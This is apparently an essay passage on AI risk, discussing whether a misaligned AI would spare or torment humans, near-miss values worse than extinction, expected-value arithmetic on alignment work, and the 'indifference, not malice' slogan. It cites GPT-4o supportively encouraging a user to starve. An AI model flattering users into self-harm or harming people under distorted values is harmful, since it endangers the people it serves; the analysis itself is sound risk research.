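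Some harms would be worse than death. Christiano argued that an AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to respecting weaker creatures. A commenter on another of Soares's essays asked in reply why it wouldn't have other faint human-like desires too, such as to watch its enemies suffer or to have arbitrary power over others. The commenter thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, they might prefer that a misaligned AI killed everyone. They were partly counting on copies of themselves living on elsewhere in the multiverse, and admitted to being very confused about how to think about this.

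The argument holds even without a multiverse. In a universe of a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth of the resources is a hundred million stars. If an AI that was only faintly kind could use that much to give people a wonderful life, a faintly cruel one could use it to do terrible things.

Christiano replied that he was arguing only against the claim that an AI would care too little to spare people. He didn't think misaligned AI caused most of the risk of astronomical suffering, and he wasn't sure that it increased the risk at all. This is reasonable, since cruel people could use an aligned AI to hurt others, but it doesn't show that a misaligned AI with many faint desires would treat people well.

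*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is more optimistic about human rulers. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The essay argues that suffering would rarely be useful to such a ruler, and that even a minuscule concern about suffering would be enough to avoid it when it wasn't useful. The strongest objection it considers is that some rulers might torture their enemies forever.

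The role scheme explains why the argument and the objection can both be right. A ruler's tiny concern about suffering can prevent it when it is a by-product, or when it is a means and another method works nearly as well, but not when the ruler has a stronger desire for suffering as an end. The essay also relies on nearly all people having some concern about suffering, which nobody can assume of an AI.

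### Near misses

An AI with almost the right values might be more dangerous than one whose values are completely wrong. An AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to keep people alive in misery. But one that wants people to exist, remember their past and talk to each other, and doesn't care whether they are in pain, might keep them alive in agony for a very long time. Yudkowsky and Soares think that getting an AI's values almost right would probably still be catastrophic, but most of their examples are of futures that lose what people value. Their claim is weaker than the claim that almost-right values can be worse than completely wrong ones.

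If a near miss can be worse than extinction, work on alignment could do harm by turning wide misses into near ones. Suppose that without such work an AI has a 5% chance of having the right values, a 5% chance of a near miss and a 90% chance of a wide miss, in which everyone dies. Suppose the work changes these chances to 20%, 15% and 65%. If success is worth 100 and extinction 0, the extra successes add 15 points to the expected value. The extra near misses cancel this gain only if near misses are worth −150 or less on average.

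Most near misses might be fairly pleasant, like the world that repeats its best day forever. If these are worth 30 and the terrible ones −1,000, the average falls to −150 only when about 17% of near misses are terrible. Nobody knows the real share, but with these invented numbers, a few terrible near misses would not be enough to make alignment work a mistake. Even a few would still be a reason to avoid designs in which a small error could produce one, as Arbital recommends, and to prefer an AI that accepts correction.

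### "Indifference, not malice"

People who explain AI risk to the public often say that the danger is indifference, not malice. This corrects the impression that films give, and it gives people a reason not to feel safe just because an AI shows no hostility. But it implies that an AI that cared about people would be safe. Someone who believes this will find a warm and supportive chatbot reassuring, although GPT-4o was being very supportive when it encouraged a user to starve. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

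The commenter who preferred extinction nevertheless defended a similar message, that a misaligned AI would kill everyone because it doesn't care at all. The commenter considered this false but thought it might be a reasonable "lie-to-children", since the full argument is too complicated for most people. Christiano replied that the message was wrong, whether or not it was too alarming, and that it was unclear whether anyone should tell adults such lies. He thought 50% was a better estimate of the chance of death, and that if people lost control of the future either way, a 50% chance would be about 70% as alarming as a 90% chance.

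The commenter worried about what readers would imagine in the other 50%. If they pictured long and happy lives, some might accept the gamble, especially those who expected to die of old age if AI development stopped. They might refuse it if some of those lives were worse than death. The slogan gives them no reason to consider that possibility, because an indifferent AI would seldom have a use for keeping people alive in misery.

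A better short version would be that an AI could kill people without hating them or ruin their lives while caring about them. It is nearly as easy to remember and includes misguided benevolence.
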